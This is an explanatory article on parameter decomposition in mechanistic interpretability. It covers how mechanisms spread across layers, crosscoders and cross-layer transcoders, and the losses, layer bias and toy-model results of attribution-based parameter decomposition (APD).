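# Parameter decomposition and mechanisms that span several layers

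## Mechanisms that span several layers, and the idea of decomposing weights

Parameter decomposition is a family of methods in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a neural network's internals which algorithm it has learned. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Parameter decomposition writes the weights of a trained network as a sum of parts. Ideally, each part carries out one piece of the learned algorithm, and any single input needs only a few parts. Researchers call such a piece a mechanism, and the network uses it on some inputs and not on others.

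A network's layers act one after another, and many interpretability tools analyze one layer at a time. But training does not require a computation to finish in the layer where it began. When a computation spans several layers, a layer-by-layer tool returns fragments of it, and a researcher then has to recognize that they belong together. In parameter decomposition, a single part can in principle contain weights from every layer. Whether the parts do so in practice depends on the method, and the three methods published since January 2025 handle this differently.

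### Layers, matrices and the residual stream

A weight matrix is a grid of weights that turns one vector (a list of numbers) into another. The simplest kind is the outer product of two vectors, $uv^\top$. Multiplying it by an input $x$ gives $u(v \cdot x)$. The dot product $v \cdot x$ measures how far $x$ points along $v$, and the output is $u$ scaled by that amount, so the matrix reads one direction and writes one direction. Every matrix is a sum of such products, and its rank is the smallest number of them needed.

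Several matrices applied in a row are equivalent to a single matrix, so networks place a nonlinear function between them. The most important one here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer computes $W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}x)$, and each entry of the vector $\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}x)$ is a neuron. Most language models are transformers, which alternate MLP layers with attention layers. An attention layer moves information between positions in a text. For each token (a word or part of one), it computes which other tokens are relevant and copies in a weighted mixture of their information. This work is divided among several attention heads, each with its own matrices.

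Each layer in a transformer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. If the stream holds $x$ before a layer, it holds $x + \mathrm{layer}(x)$ afterwards. Whatever an early layer writes stays available to all later layers until one of them cancels it. The boundaries between layers therefore mean less than a drawing of stacked boxes suggests.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "mentions a dog". A plane has at most two perpendicular directions, so five features stored in a plane must overlap. If their directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, and reading one feature also picks up about 0.31 of the value of any neighbour that is present. This causes little error if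 the features rarely occur together. As a result of superposition, a single neuron usually takes part in several jobs and a single job involves several neurons, which may be in different layers.

### Two layers that share one function

Let $x$ be the residual stream's value along one direction. The network's task is to turn $x$ into $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, which doubles positive values and leaves negative ones unchanged. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer toy model on many copies of this function. One neuron would be enough for one copy, but suppose training has split the computation between the two layers. Layer 1 adds $0.6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, so a positive $x$ becomes $1.6x$. Layer 2 then adds a quarter of that, $0.4x$, which brings the total to $2x$. For negative $x$, neither layer adds anything.

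The standard way to find out what some weights contribute is to ablate them, which means scaling them down, partly or to zero, and checking whether the output changes. For positive $x$, full ablation gives the following results.

| Part removed | Output | Loss against $2x$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | $2x$ | $0$ |
| layer 2's part | $1.6x$ | $0.4x$ |
| layer 1's part | $1.25x$ | $0.75x$ |
| both | $x$ | $x$ |

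Adding the losses measured one layer at a time gives $1.15x$, which overstates the joint loss of $x$. The extra $0.15x$ is $0.25 \times 0.6x$, the share of layer 2's contribution that it computes from what layer 1 has just added. Removing either layer's part destroys that share, so the sum includes it twice.

This is nearly a case of parallel sharing, where several layers each contribute part of the same function to the same output. In a pure case, layer 2 would add $0.4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ computed from the original $x$, and the losses of $0.6x$ and $0.4x$ would add up exactly.

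In a sequential mechanism, by contrast, one layer computes an intermediate result that a later layer uses for a different step. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ each be 0 or 1. Layer 1 writes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ to an unused direction, so $h$ is 1 only when $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Layer 2 then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h+c-1)$, which is 1 only when all three inputs are 1. In that case, removing layer 1's part, layer 2's part, or both changes the output from 1 to 0, so each layer on its own appears responsible for the entire result. An account that merged the two layers into one step would still predict the output correctly, but it would leave out $h$, which a person trying to understand the algorithm wants to know about.

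### What activations suggest about real networks

The earliest evidence on whether trained language models do anything like this came from activations, the vectors that a network computes on a particular input. Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, studied BERT, a 12-layer transformer. They reasoned that the stream after any layer is the sum of all changes so far, so they fitted one dictionary of directions to the activations of all layers, with each activation represented as a sparse combination of dictionary entries.

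Several of those entries developed gradually across layers. One responded to the word "left" in the sense of departing. At layer 0 it was no more active on "left" as a verb than on "left" in its other uses. By layer 2 it was more active on the verb, and by layer 4 this single direction nearly separated the two groups. A simple classifier on its activation identified the verb with an F1 score of 96.5, compared with 96.3 for a BERT model fine-tuned to tag parts of speech. Another entry, for runs of consecutive adjectives, began to appear at layer 4 and became reliable at layer 8. Some information therefore builds up over several layers, but the curves are not enough to tell whether those layers share one computation or perform successive ones.

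Three years later, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic gave a reason to expect layers to share a step of a computation, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Because the residual stream only adds things up, two successive layers can be redrawn as "almost parallel branches", with one extra connection from the earlier to the later. In the example with $x$, that connection carries the $0.15x$. A model with more layers than a computation has steps might naturally divide a step between layers, which the group called cross-layer superposition.

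To look for it they introduced the crosscoder. Its predecessor, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild the activations of one layer from a small number of active features. A crosscoder does this for many layers with a single shared set of features. If $a^l$ is the activation at layer $l$, the crosscoder computes its features and then its reconstructions as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l W^l_{enc}\,a^l + b_{enc}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^l = W^l_{dec}\,f + b^l_{dec}.$$

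Training minimises the reconstruction error in all layers plus a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Each feature has a separate output direction for each layer, so its direction in layer 5 can differ from its direction in layer 9. In the single dictionary of Yun and colleagues, each feature had one fixed direction across all layers.

On an 18-layer model, a crosscoder reached a lower loss than 18 separate autoencoders with the same total number of features, though with a large training budget it needed about twice the computation to reach a given loss. Most of its features were strongest in one layer, but many faded slowly in the layers before and after it, keeping substantial weight across most of the model, and their directions drifted from layer to layer. Lindsey and colleagues noted that this gradual formation is consistent with cross-layer superposition, but would also appear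 if one layer produced the whole feature and the next only amplified it. They thought circuit analysis would be needed to distinguish the two.

Later measurements make the spread look even weaker. *fmxcoders* (2026) presents a redesigned crosscoder and argues that the standard design largely fails to recover cross-layer features. A standard crosscoder's output weights do spread evenly over the layers, but in the paper's tests only one or two layers, on average, effectively drove each feature's activation. The redesigned version found 3 to 13 times as many semantically coherent features in four language models. Cross-layer features may therefore well exist, but the standard crosscoder may have missed them, which weakens the earlier evidence that relied on it. Shi and colleagues rightly distinguish features that persist through many layers from features that many layers form jointly. Persistent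 features are well documented in language models, while the evidence from activations for jointly formed features remains suggestive.

### Stand-ins for the MLP layers

Crosscoders describe what a network represents. Researchers who want to trace a computation need something that also captures how one representation leads to the next, and for this they use transcoders, which predict the output of an MLP layer from its input by way of sparse features. In the cross-layer transcoder of Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and may write to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. With $a^{\ell'}$ now standing for the features that read at layer $\ell'$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

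$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

This shortens the explanation considerably. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained one layer at a time showed a chain of seven features, all about Copenhagen, each activating the next. In the cross-layer version, features at layer 1 accounted for the whole chain. For a capital-city analogy of this kind, the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

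Letting one transcoder feature write to several layers is desirable for parallel sharing and simple amplification, but it can also erase real intermediate steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their cross-layer transcoder has a different causal structure from the underlying model. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, which set off a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another. None of this is visible in the cross-layer graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the failure in a Boolean toy model with a known algorithm. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that gave the same behaviour.

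The example with $a$, $b$ and $c$ shows how easily this can happen. A single early feature $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c-2)$ that writes straight to layer 2's output is right on all eight binary inputs without computing $h$. The difference appears only on unusual inputs. For example, when $a=b=0$ and $c=2$, the original network returns 1 and the shortcut returns 0.

### Dividing the weights themselves

Both tools explain a network through objects that are not part of it. Crosscoders decompose activations, which Braun and colleagues describe as the result of a network's mechanisms, and decomposing the results does not immediately decompose the mechanisms. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, that the substitute functions have a different mathematical form from the network's own layers. This makes it hard to tell which weights to edit to change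 a behaviour, or how the network will act on data unlike the data studied.

The alternative is to divide the weights. In *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey, one of the researchers behind the approach, explained to Filan that flattening every weight matrix into a list and joining the lists end to end represents the entire network as one long vector. The space containing this vector is called parameter space. A parameter component is another vector in that space that a method proposes as one mechanism. It has an entry for every weight in the network, though most may be zero, so the same kind of vector can describe a mechanism in one layer or across five.

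Braun and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. They argue that a single vector in parameter space corresponds to this fact, even though neurons scattered over several layers may implement it. On inputs where the network uses the fact, changing the weights along that vector changes the output. On other inputs, setting the weights to zero along that vector should make no difference.

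Infinitely many sets of vectors add up to the same network, and most explain nothing. Three criteria narrow the choice. Faithfulness means that the components sum to the network's weights. Minimality means that as few components as possible are needed to reproduce the network's behaviour on any given input, although the total over all inputs may be large. Simplicity means that each component involves as little computational machinery as possible, which Braun and colleagues measure by adding up the ranks of the component's matrices over all layers.

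Each criterion rules out something that the others let through. A single component equal to the whole network is perfectly faithful, and it is minimal too, since every input needs just one component; only simplicity rejects it. A neuron-by-neuron description is accurate, but it is needlessly long, and its units mix several jobs. (Bushnaq and colleagues have since added a fourth criterion: any selection of components that includes the necessary ones must reproduce the output, whichever of the unnecessary ones it also includes.)

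For the two layers that double $x$, the criteria favour a single component that covers both. The shared function uses one read-write pair in each of four matrices, the input and output matrices of the two MLP layers. It has a total rank of 4 as one component and ranks of 2 and 2 as two components, one per layer, so the two options are equally simple. But every positive $x$ needs both halves, so the split version has two active components where one would do, which makes it less minimal.

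The same reasoning would merge the two steps of the sequential example if no input ever needs one without the other. If another mechanism also used $h$, it would be better to keep the steps separate, because inputs that need only the first step would no longer activate the weights for the second. Filan illustrated the general concern with a car. The steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever the car is moving, so he asked whether a decomposition would treat them as one mechanism. Sharkey replied that it depends on which function of the car one wants to explain, and agreed that a method can separate mechanisms only if the data include cases that distinguish them. A component that spans two layers therefore shows that the network uses those weights together on the data in question, but not that they perform one function.

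The criteria also depend slightly on how a function is divided among layers. A single layer that computed $x + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ would need a total rank of 2, half that of the version shared across layers, even though the function is the same. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of simplicity still slightly privileges layers, and that their method may have more difficulty finding components that span more layers.

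Memory is also a problem, because a component with an entry for every weight takes as much memory as the network itself, and a large network might need thousands of components. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore build components from rank-one matrices that each belong to a single weight matrix. In the example, this gives four separate pieces, two per layer, and none contains any information about the others. We can therefore ask of each method whether it returns the doubling of $x$ as one component with weights in both layers, or as unlinked pieces that someone must afterwards recognise as parts of the same mechanism.

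## January 2025: components that cover the whole network at once

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) was the first of the three methods and takes the idea of a parameter component most literally. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq, Stefan Heimersheim, Jake Mendel and Lee Sharkey published it in January 2025 from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Every APD component is a full vector in parameter space, so a single component can represent the doubling of $x$ from the start of training, with no pieces to assemble later. Whether training finds that component depends on three losses and on a rule for deciding which components the network uses on a given input.

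### The training procedure

Let $\theta^*$ be the trained network's weights and $P_1,\dots,P_C$ the components, where $P_{c,l,i,j}$ is the entry of component $c$ in row $i$ and column $j$ of weight matrix $l$. The components begin as random numbers. A faithfulness loss pulls their sum towards the network:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}=\sum_{l,i,j}\Big(\theta^*_{l,i,j}-\sum_{c=1}^{C}P_{c,l,i,j}\Big)^2 .$$

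This loss also limits how finely APD can divide a network. Suppose a layer applies the same $d$-dimensional linear map to every input. A transcoder can describe that map with more and narrower features as its dictionary grows. Braun and colleagues argue that APD would learn one component of rank $d$, because a larger set of specialised approximations would not sum to the original weights.

The next step is to estimate how much each component matters on a given input. An exact answer would require running the network with every possible combination of components removed, which for 100 components means about $10^{30}$ runs. APD uses gradients instead. A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes when a weight changes slightly. Multiplying it by the component's entry for that weight, and adding up over all weights, gives an estimate of what removing the component would do. Write $g_{o,l}(x)$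 for the gradients of output $o$ with respect to the weights in matrix $l$, and $P_{c,l}$ for the component's entries in that matrix, both laid out as lists. If the network has $d_L$ outputs, the component's attribution is

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d_L}\sum_{o}\Big(\sum_{l} g_{o,l}(x)\cdot P_{c,l}\Big)^2}\,.$$

The inner sum runs over all matrices, so the contributions from different layers combine into one number before the squaring.

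In the doubling example, the output for positive $x$ is $x(1+0.6)(1+0.25)=2x$. If one component holds everything that both layers add, removing it lowers the output by $x$, but the inner sum of its attribution is $2.3x$. Layer 1's strength of 0.6 is the product of a reading weight and a writing weight, which each contribute $0.6\times1.25x=0.75x$ to that sum. Layer 2's two weights contribute $0.4x$ each. Most of the excess arises because the estimate counts each layer twice, once for its reading weight and once for its writing weight. This double counting does less harm than its size suggests, because APD uses the attributions only to rank components, and doubling all of them doesn't change the ranking. For negative $x$, both neurons are off, so the gradients and the attribution are zero.

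APD then keeps the highest attributions and drops the rest. It does this over a whole batch of inputs, a procedure called batch top-k, so $k$ is the average number of components per input. In one experiment $k$ was 1.28 and a batch held 2,048 inputs, which gave 2,621 places to distribute; one input might receive three of them and another none. Write $s_c(x)=1$ for a component that APD keeps on input $x$ and $s_c(x)=0$ for one that it drops. The network now runs a second time with only the kept components as its weights, and the minimality loss compares the two outputs:

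$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}(x)=D\Big(f(x\,|\,\theta^*),\;f\big(x\,\big|\,\textstyle\sum_c s_c(x)P_c\big)\Big),$$

where $D$ is a measure of distance such as the mean squared error. Training changes the kept components until they reproduce the output by themselves. They might do so through a different computation from the network's own, so Braun and colleagues sometimes also required them to match activations inside the network. Matching all of these would be a mistake, because theory predicts that unused components add some noise that the nonlinearities later remove. Which activations to match remained an open problem.

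The last loss keeps each component simple. Ideally it would add up the ranks of the matrices in the active components, but rank changes in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow. APD therefore works with singular values. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces whose reading directions are mutually perpendicular, as are their writing directions. The singular values are the strengths of these pieces, and the rank is the number of them that are not zero. If $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in matrix $l$, the simplicity loss is

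$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}(x)=\sum_{c}s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p,\qquad 0<p\le 1 .$$

For a single matrix, the inner sum is the $p$-th power of its Schatten-$p$ norm. When $p$ is below 1, one strong piece has a smaller penalty than two pieces of half the strength, so weak pieces tend to shrink to zero. The full objective is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}}$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ chosen by hand.

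### One switch for all layers

The switch $s_c(x)$ has no layer index, so it applies to a component's weights in every layer at once. For each input, APD either keeps all of those weights in the second run or removes them all.

A component need not span several layers, since all but one of its matrices may be zero. Training has to bring the parts of a mechanism together. Suppose that component A holds layer 1's half of the doubling, component B holds layer 2's half, and only one component can be used for each input. The attributions are $1.5x$ for A and $0.8x$ for B, so the second run uses A alone and returns $1.6x$ where it should return $2x$. The minimality loss now pushes A's output up. Increasing A's weights in layer 1 would do that, but the components would no longer sum to the network, so the faithfulness loss would rise. Moving layer 2's weights from B to A raises A's output without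 changing the sum, which satisfies both losses.

If two components can be active on each input, that pressure largely disappears. A and B both run, the output is right, and the total rank is 4 whether the function counts as one component or two. So whether APD returns the doubling of $x$ as one component can depend on $k$, which the researcher sets.

The principle behind the losses does prefer the single unit. Braun and colleagues started from minimum description length, the idea that the best account of some data is the shortest. To describe what the network did on an input, one lists the active components. Naming one of $C$ components takes $\log_2 C$ bits, and they charge a further $\alpha$ bits for each unit of rank, which gives

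$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}}(x)=\sum_{c\ \text{active}}\Big(\log_2 C+\alpha\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big).$$

With 128 components, naming one takes 7 bits. On each positive $x$, describing the doubling takes $14+4\alpha$ bits if its two halves are separate components, and $7+4\alpha$ if they are merged into one. If other inputs need only one of the halves, the merged component uses $2\alpha$ unnecessary bits on each of those inputs. When $\alpha$ is also 7, merging saves bits overall only if the halves occur together more than twice as often as apart. So $\alpha$ determines how finely the network is decomposed, and at $\alpha=0$ everything merges back into the original network. The calculation is the same whether or not the two halves lie in the same layer.

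The penalty on rank is the weaker part of the derivation. In the comments on Apollo Research's announcement of APD, a reader asked why a rank-two component should take $2\alpha$ bits to describe when the method computes only one attribution for it. If a single number is enough, description length justifies only the term for naming components, and the penalty on rank is a separate preference. One of the researchers replied that the idea was to record an attribution for each rank-one piece, but conceded that the method doesn't need those separate numbers and that this part of the mathematics was still unsatisfying.

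### What whole-network components cost

Each component is as large as the network, so memory use grows roughly as $N^2$ in the worst case, where the number of components rises in proportion to the number of weights $N$. Even for a language model with 28 million weights in its layers, which is tiny by current standards, 10,000 components would contain 280 billion numbers and take up more than a terabyte at four bytes each.

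Braun and colleagues expected that versions needing less compute would be possible. But two of the changes they proposed, restricting components to fewer layers and decomposing one layer at a time, would limit or remove the components' ability to span layers. Apollo Research's announcement described another approach, which first finds rank-one pieces and then groups them into larger components so as to minimise the description length. The successor method, SPD, adopted the first step of this approach in June 2025.

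Running time is also a problem. The attribution formula needs the gradient of each output separately, so every training step requires one backward pass (which calculates gradients) per output. That is feasible for a toy model with 100 outputs, but a language model has one output for every token in its vocabulary, often 50,000 or more. Braun and colleagues thought that random sampling might reduce the number of passes to one.

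Sharkey told Filan that the group chose $k$ by searching for the value that gave the right mechanisms, which they could do because they already knew the mechanisms in their toy models. Nobody knows them in advance for a network they are trying to understand. Even in a toy model, the choice was awkward. In a task with 100 possible inputs, each present 1% of the time, an average of one is present at once, which suggests $k=1$. But some batches exceed that average, and APD then has an incentive to pack two functions into one component. The group mostly used 1.28, which almost always allowed enough active components, but when there were more than needed, part of a function ended up in a second component.

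The weights on the loss terms mattered even more than $k$, while the learning-rate schedule, the batch size, the number of steps and the exponent $p$ made little difference. Braun and colleagues had fewer such problems with larger toy models and suspected that interference between functions in very small networks was part of the cause. They also tried a version without $k$ that penalised the attributions directly. It worked less well, and they did not know why.

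Gradients bring a different risk. They show the effect of a small change to the weights, but removing a component is a large change, and its effect can be very different. Attention layers are the standard example. An attention head turns scores into proportions with a function called softmax. If one of two positions has a score 10 points higher than the other, it receives 99.995% of the attention. Suppose one component is responsible for that lead. Removing it would make the scores equal, so the position's share would fall by about 50 percentage points. The gradient predicts a fall of only about 0.05 percentage points, because softmax is nearly flat when one score is so far ahead. APD could therefore dismiss a component because the network relies on it so heavily.

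It is less clear how often this happens. In an early version, the group removed components one at a time, mostly on a small network with hand-set weights, and got attributions that barely differed from the gradient ones. A commenter on the announcement reported close agreement in larger models too. However, APD's toy models had no attention layers, so they could not have shown the problem. The researchers planned to replace gradients with masks trained alongside the components.

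These estimates matter because APD uses them in place of a stricter test that it never runs. Braun and colleagues count a component as inactive only if one can remove it, partly or fully and in any combination with other inactive components, without changing the output. A fake decomposition would pass a weaker test. For example, one could train a set of specialist networks from scratch, each for one kind of input, and add a last component equal to $\theta^*$ minus their sum. The components would then add up to exactly $\theta^*$ and one specialist would suffice on any input, yet the specialists may have nothing in common with the network's own mechanisms. Removing them in arbitrary combinations would reveal this, since most of the resulting sums would compute nonsense.

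The strict test also assumes that mechanisms add up linearly in the weights. Braun and colleagues call this parameter linearity and regard whether it holds in real networks as an empirical question. It held approximately in their toy models, and current theories of computation in superposition are compatible with it. Shi and colleagues note that Olah and colleagues, in a 2025 report on interference between weights, question the assumption and name APD among the methods that depend on it.

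### Why rank favours a single layer

APD lets a component use every layer, but its measure of simplicity "does in fact privilege layers", as Sharkey told Filan. Rank is a property of a single matrix, so APD has to compute the rank of each matrix in a component separately and add up the ranks. Doubling $x$ therefore has a total rank of 2 when one layer does it but 4 when two layers share it, which makes the second description $2\alpha$ bits longer.

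The loss that APD minimises has a milder form of this bias. Suppose a function uses several equally strong neurons that all read one direction and write one direction. In a single layer, the singular value of each matrix is proportional to the square root of the number of neurons. Splitting the neurons evenly between two layers doubles the number of matrices but divides each singular value by $\sqrt2$, so the penalty rises by a factor of $2^{1-p/2}$. At $p=0.9$, the value used for the two-layer toy model, the penalty rises by 46%, compared with 100% for rank itself.

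APD's components must sum to the network's existing weights, so APD cannot avoid this penalty by moving a function into one layer. But the bias can affect how APD divides weights between components. Suppose a component's only weights in a matrix are a few with a singular value of 0.3. At $p=1$ they add 0.3 to its penalty. Suppose also that another component has a singular value of 1 in that matrix, and that it writes in the same direction but reads a perpendicular one. Adding the weights to this second component raises its singular value only to $\sqrt{1^2+0.3^2}\approx1.04$. The simplicity loss is then lower when the weights are in the wrong component.

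Braun and colleagues may have seen this happen. In the network with hand-set weights, whose functions were spread over two layers, two components lacked some of their output weights, which appeared in other components instead. All neurons in that network write to the same output, so absorption incurs little penalty. The group suggested that one possible cause was over-penalising weights that were alone in their layer. But the network was also hard to decompose for other reasons, and a single hand-picked run is not enough to distinguish between the explanations.

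### The search for a measure that ignores layers

The method needs a measure that stays the same when a function moves between layers. Braun and colleagues suggested, explicitly as speculation, some version of the local learning coefficient. This quantity comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weight settings give the same behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains it in terms of the volume of parameter space around a trained network where the loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. A low $\lambda$ means that many nearby weight settings work almost equally well, so the network is effectively simple.

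The doubling of $x$ shows the appeal. If the residual stream is a single number, each matrix is a single weight. For positive $x$, the one-layer version then outputs $x(1+w_1w_2)$, and its loss is at its minimum wherever $w_1w_2=1$, which is a curve in a plane. The two-layer version outputs $x(1+w_1w_2)(1+w_3w_4)$, and its loss is at its minimum wherever the two brackets multiply to 2, which is a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space. In both cases, there is only one direction in which a small step makes the output wrong. The loss grows with the square of that step, so the acceptable region has a thickness proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. This makes $\lambda$ ½ for both versions, whereas rank gives 2 for the one-layer version and 4 for the two-layer version.

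This would be hard to turn into a loss for APD. The ordinary coefficient describes a whole network. The weight-refined coefficient, which Braun and colleagues had in mind, is measured by varying only a chosen set of weights, such as one attention head, and keeping the others fixed. A parameter component doesn't correspond to such a set, because it may have an entry for every weight, and other components may have entries for the same weights. Researchers also estimate the coefficient by sampling many nearby weight settings, which would be slow to repeat for each component at each training step.

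Before APD, *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had already set out to find a description of a network that does not depend on how its weights happen to be arranged. It defined an effective parameter count, the number of parameters that matter to the computation. In the single-number example, this count would be one for either version. The paper also explained why singular learning theory is not entirely suited to a network's internals and proposed modifications, including a loss based on the network's behaviour and a form of the theory for finite data.

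Later work has strengthened the case for the coefficient as a measure of complexity. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extended the minimum description length principle to neural networks and proved that a code exists whose excess length, in the limit of large amounts of data, involves the local learning coefficient. In experiments on the Pythia family of language models, estimates of the coefficient closely tracked how far the models could be compressed, in some cases linearly. Braun and colleagues' suggestion requires this link between description length and the coefficient for individual components, but the paper studied it only for entire models.

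*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) took a different approach to finding directions in parameter space. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), it looks for a few active directions per input that reconstruct the gradients of a divergence, rather than the weights. It does not provide a replacement for rank.

The direct successors of APD kept the bias. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) still defines a simple component as one that spans as few matrices and as few ranks as possible. By 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues had found that rank can also be a misleading measure of simplicity within a single matrix, because some of their rank-one pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along the reading direction or against it. They added a penalty on how often each piece is active,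 which discourages such combinations but doesn't address the preference for single layers. They write that a principled, general measure of a piece's computational simplicity "remains an open problem".

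## The two-layer test model and the first results

Although APD is biased toward components in a single layer, it found components that span two layers in a small network that Braun and colleagues trained to test this. The network doubles 100 numbers at once, with half of its neurons in one MLP layer and half in the next. It extends a model with a single MLP layer, in which it is easier to see why neurons share functions.

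### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

Each input to the one-layer model is a list of 100 features. A feature is zero 99% of the time and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1, so on average one feature is active. For every feature $x_i$, the network should return $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$.

A fixed matrix $W_E$ gives each feature its own random direction of length 1 in a residual stream of width 1,000. The MLP layer, which has 50 neurons, reads the stream and adds its output to it. The transpose $W_E^\top$, also fixed, then reads the 100 outputs from the stream:

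$$\hat y = W_E^\top W_E\,x + W_E^\top W_{out}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{in}W_E\,x).$$

Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.03. The first term is therefore close to $x$, so the MLP has to supply $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. In narrower streams, the features interfered more and the network performed worse.

A naive solution uses one neuron for each of the first 50 functions and ignores the other 50. When an ignored feature is active, it is positive half the time. Its squared error averages 1/3 when it is positive and is zero otherwise, so the average is 1/6 per ignored feature and 1/12, or about 0.083, over all 100. The trained network had a lower loss and responded to all 100 features about equally. With half as many neurons as functions, it can only do this if neurons contribute to several functions each.

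If features $i$ and $j$ share a neuron, an active $i$ also changes output $j$. Sharkey explained to Filan that spreading each function over several neurons limits this interference, because any two functions then have only a few neurons in common. Sparse inputs also help, although about a quarter of them still have two or more active features.

To find out which neurons serve which feature, suppose that only feature $i$ is active and that $x_i$ is positive. Neuron $k$ receives $r_{ki}\,x_i$, where $r_{ki}$ is the entry of $W_{in}W_E$ for that neuron and feature. If $r_{ki}$ is positive, the ReLU passes this on unchanged, and the neuron adds $w_{ik}\,r_{ki}\,x_i$ to output $i$, where $w_{ik}$ is the corresponding entry of $W_E^\top W_{out}$. Braun and colleagues call the product

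$$c_{ki}=w_{ik}\,r_{ki}$$

the neuron's contribution to feature $i$. The output is then $x_i$ times one plus the sum of these contributions, so perfect doubling needs a sum of 1. (A neuron with two negative weights also has a positive product, although it fires only when $x_i$ is negative.)

The trained network does not fully double its input. Setting feature 42 to 1 and all others to 0 gives an output of about 1.6 instead of 2, so the contributions add up to roughly 0.6. Larger output weights would correct this, but Braun and colleagues expect them to also increase the errors elsewhere and raise the total loss.

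### APD on a single layer

APD had already succeeded on a simpler network, which stores features in fewer dimensions than there are features and is trained to reconstruct them. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$. When only feature $i$ is active, only column $i$ of $W$ matters, so the ideal components are the individual columns. Braun and colleagues tested five features in two dimensions and 40 features in ten. The average cosine similarity between the network's columns and the best-matching components was 0.998 in the small network and 0.996 in the larger one, where 1 means the same direction. However, the components' columns were only 89% and 94% of the correct length, respectively. A singular value decomposition could not have found these columns, because it returns at most two parts for the small network and ten for the larger one.

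In the one-layer doubling model, the ideal component for feature $i$ consists of the part of $W_{in}$ that reads the feature's direction and the part of $W_{out}$ that writes to it. Each part can involve many neurons and still have rank one, because it reads from or writes to only one direction in the residual stream. If a neuron serves several features, its weights are divided among several components.

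Braun and colleagues decomposed only the MLP weights. They started with 130 components to keep at least 100, since some "die" during training, meaning that no input activates them any more. For each feature, they found a component that used the same neurons as the original network, with a similar pattern of contributions. The network's own contributions include interference from other features, which a single component should leave out, so the two patterns should not match perfectly. But the components were also too weak, largely because a $k$ of 1.28 often spread one function over several of them.

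Similar contributions do not prove that a component can work on its own, so the group also tested the components by ablation. They removed a random half of the components, keeping those that corresponded to the active features in one set of runs and removing them in another. When only feature 42 was active, removing unrelated components barely changed the shape of the output over 10,000 samples. On the training distribution, the error rose only a little when the relevant components were kept and much more when they were removed.

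This test comes closer to the strict definition of an inactive component than anything in APD's training, because it removes many components in random combinations. It still samples only a few of the possible combinations, and it removes each component completely, so it does not check partial ablation. It also exposed a flaw in some components, which contained part of a second feature's function. Removing one of these could increase the error even when its main feature was inactive, so the errors in each set of runs formed two clusters.

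Another test used 100,000 inputs with one active feature each and allowed APD only one component per input. The error was large for a noticeable minority of features, whose functions APD had split between components. Training with $k=1$ reduced the number of these features but, as expected, produced more components that carried two functions.

### Splitting the neurons between two layers

For the two-layer model, Braun and colleagues kept the 100 features, the task and the width of the residual stream, but placed 25 neurons in each of two successive MLP layers. The trained network behaved much like the one-layer version, treating all features about equally, and it used neurons in both layers to compute a feature's output.

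APD started with 200 components this time. The group again found components that matched the network's computation for individual features, with large contributions from neurons in both layers. They repeated the ablation test and got similar results. Removing components for inactive features did little harm, while removing the relevant one did a lot. APD can therefore return one component with weights in two layers for this kind of function, without a separate step to join the parts from each layer.

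The evidence that the components match the network consists of plots of individual features, without an overall score like the cosine similarities for the simpler model. The contribution measure also treats the second layer as if it received the original input directly. In the earlier two-layer example, it gives 0.6 and 0.25, so it misses the $0.15x$ that layer 2 computes from layer 1's output. The ablation test includes that effect because it runs both layers in sequence.

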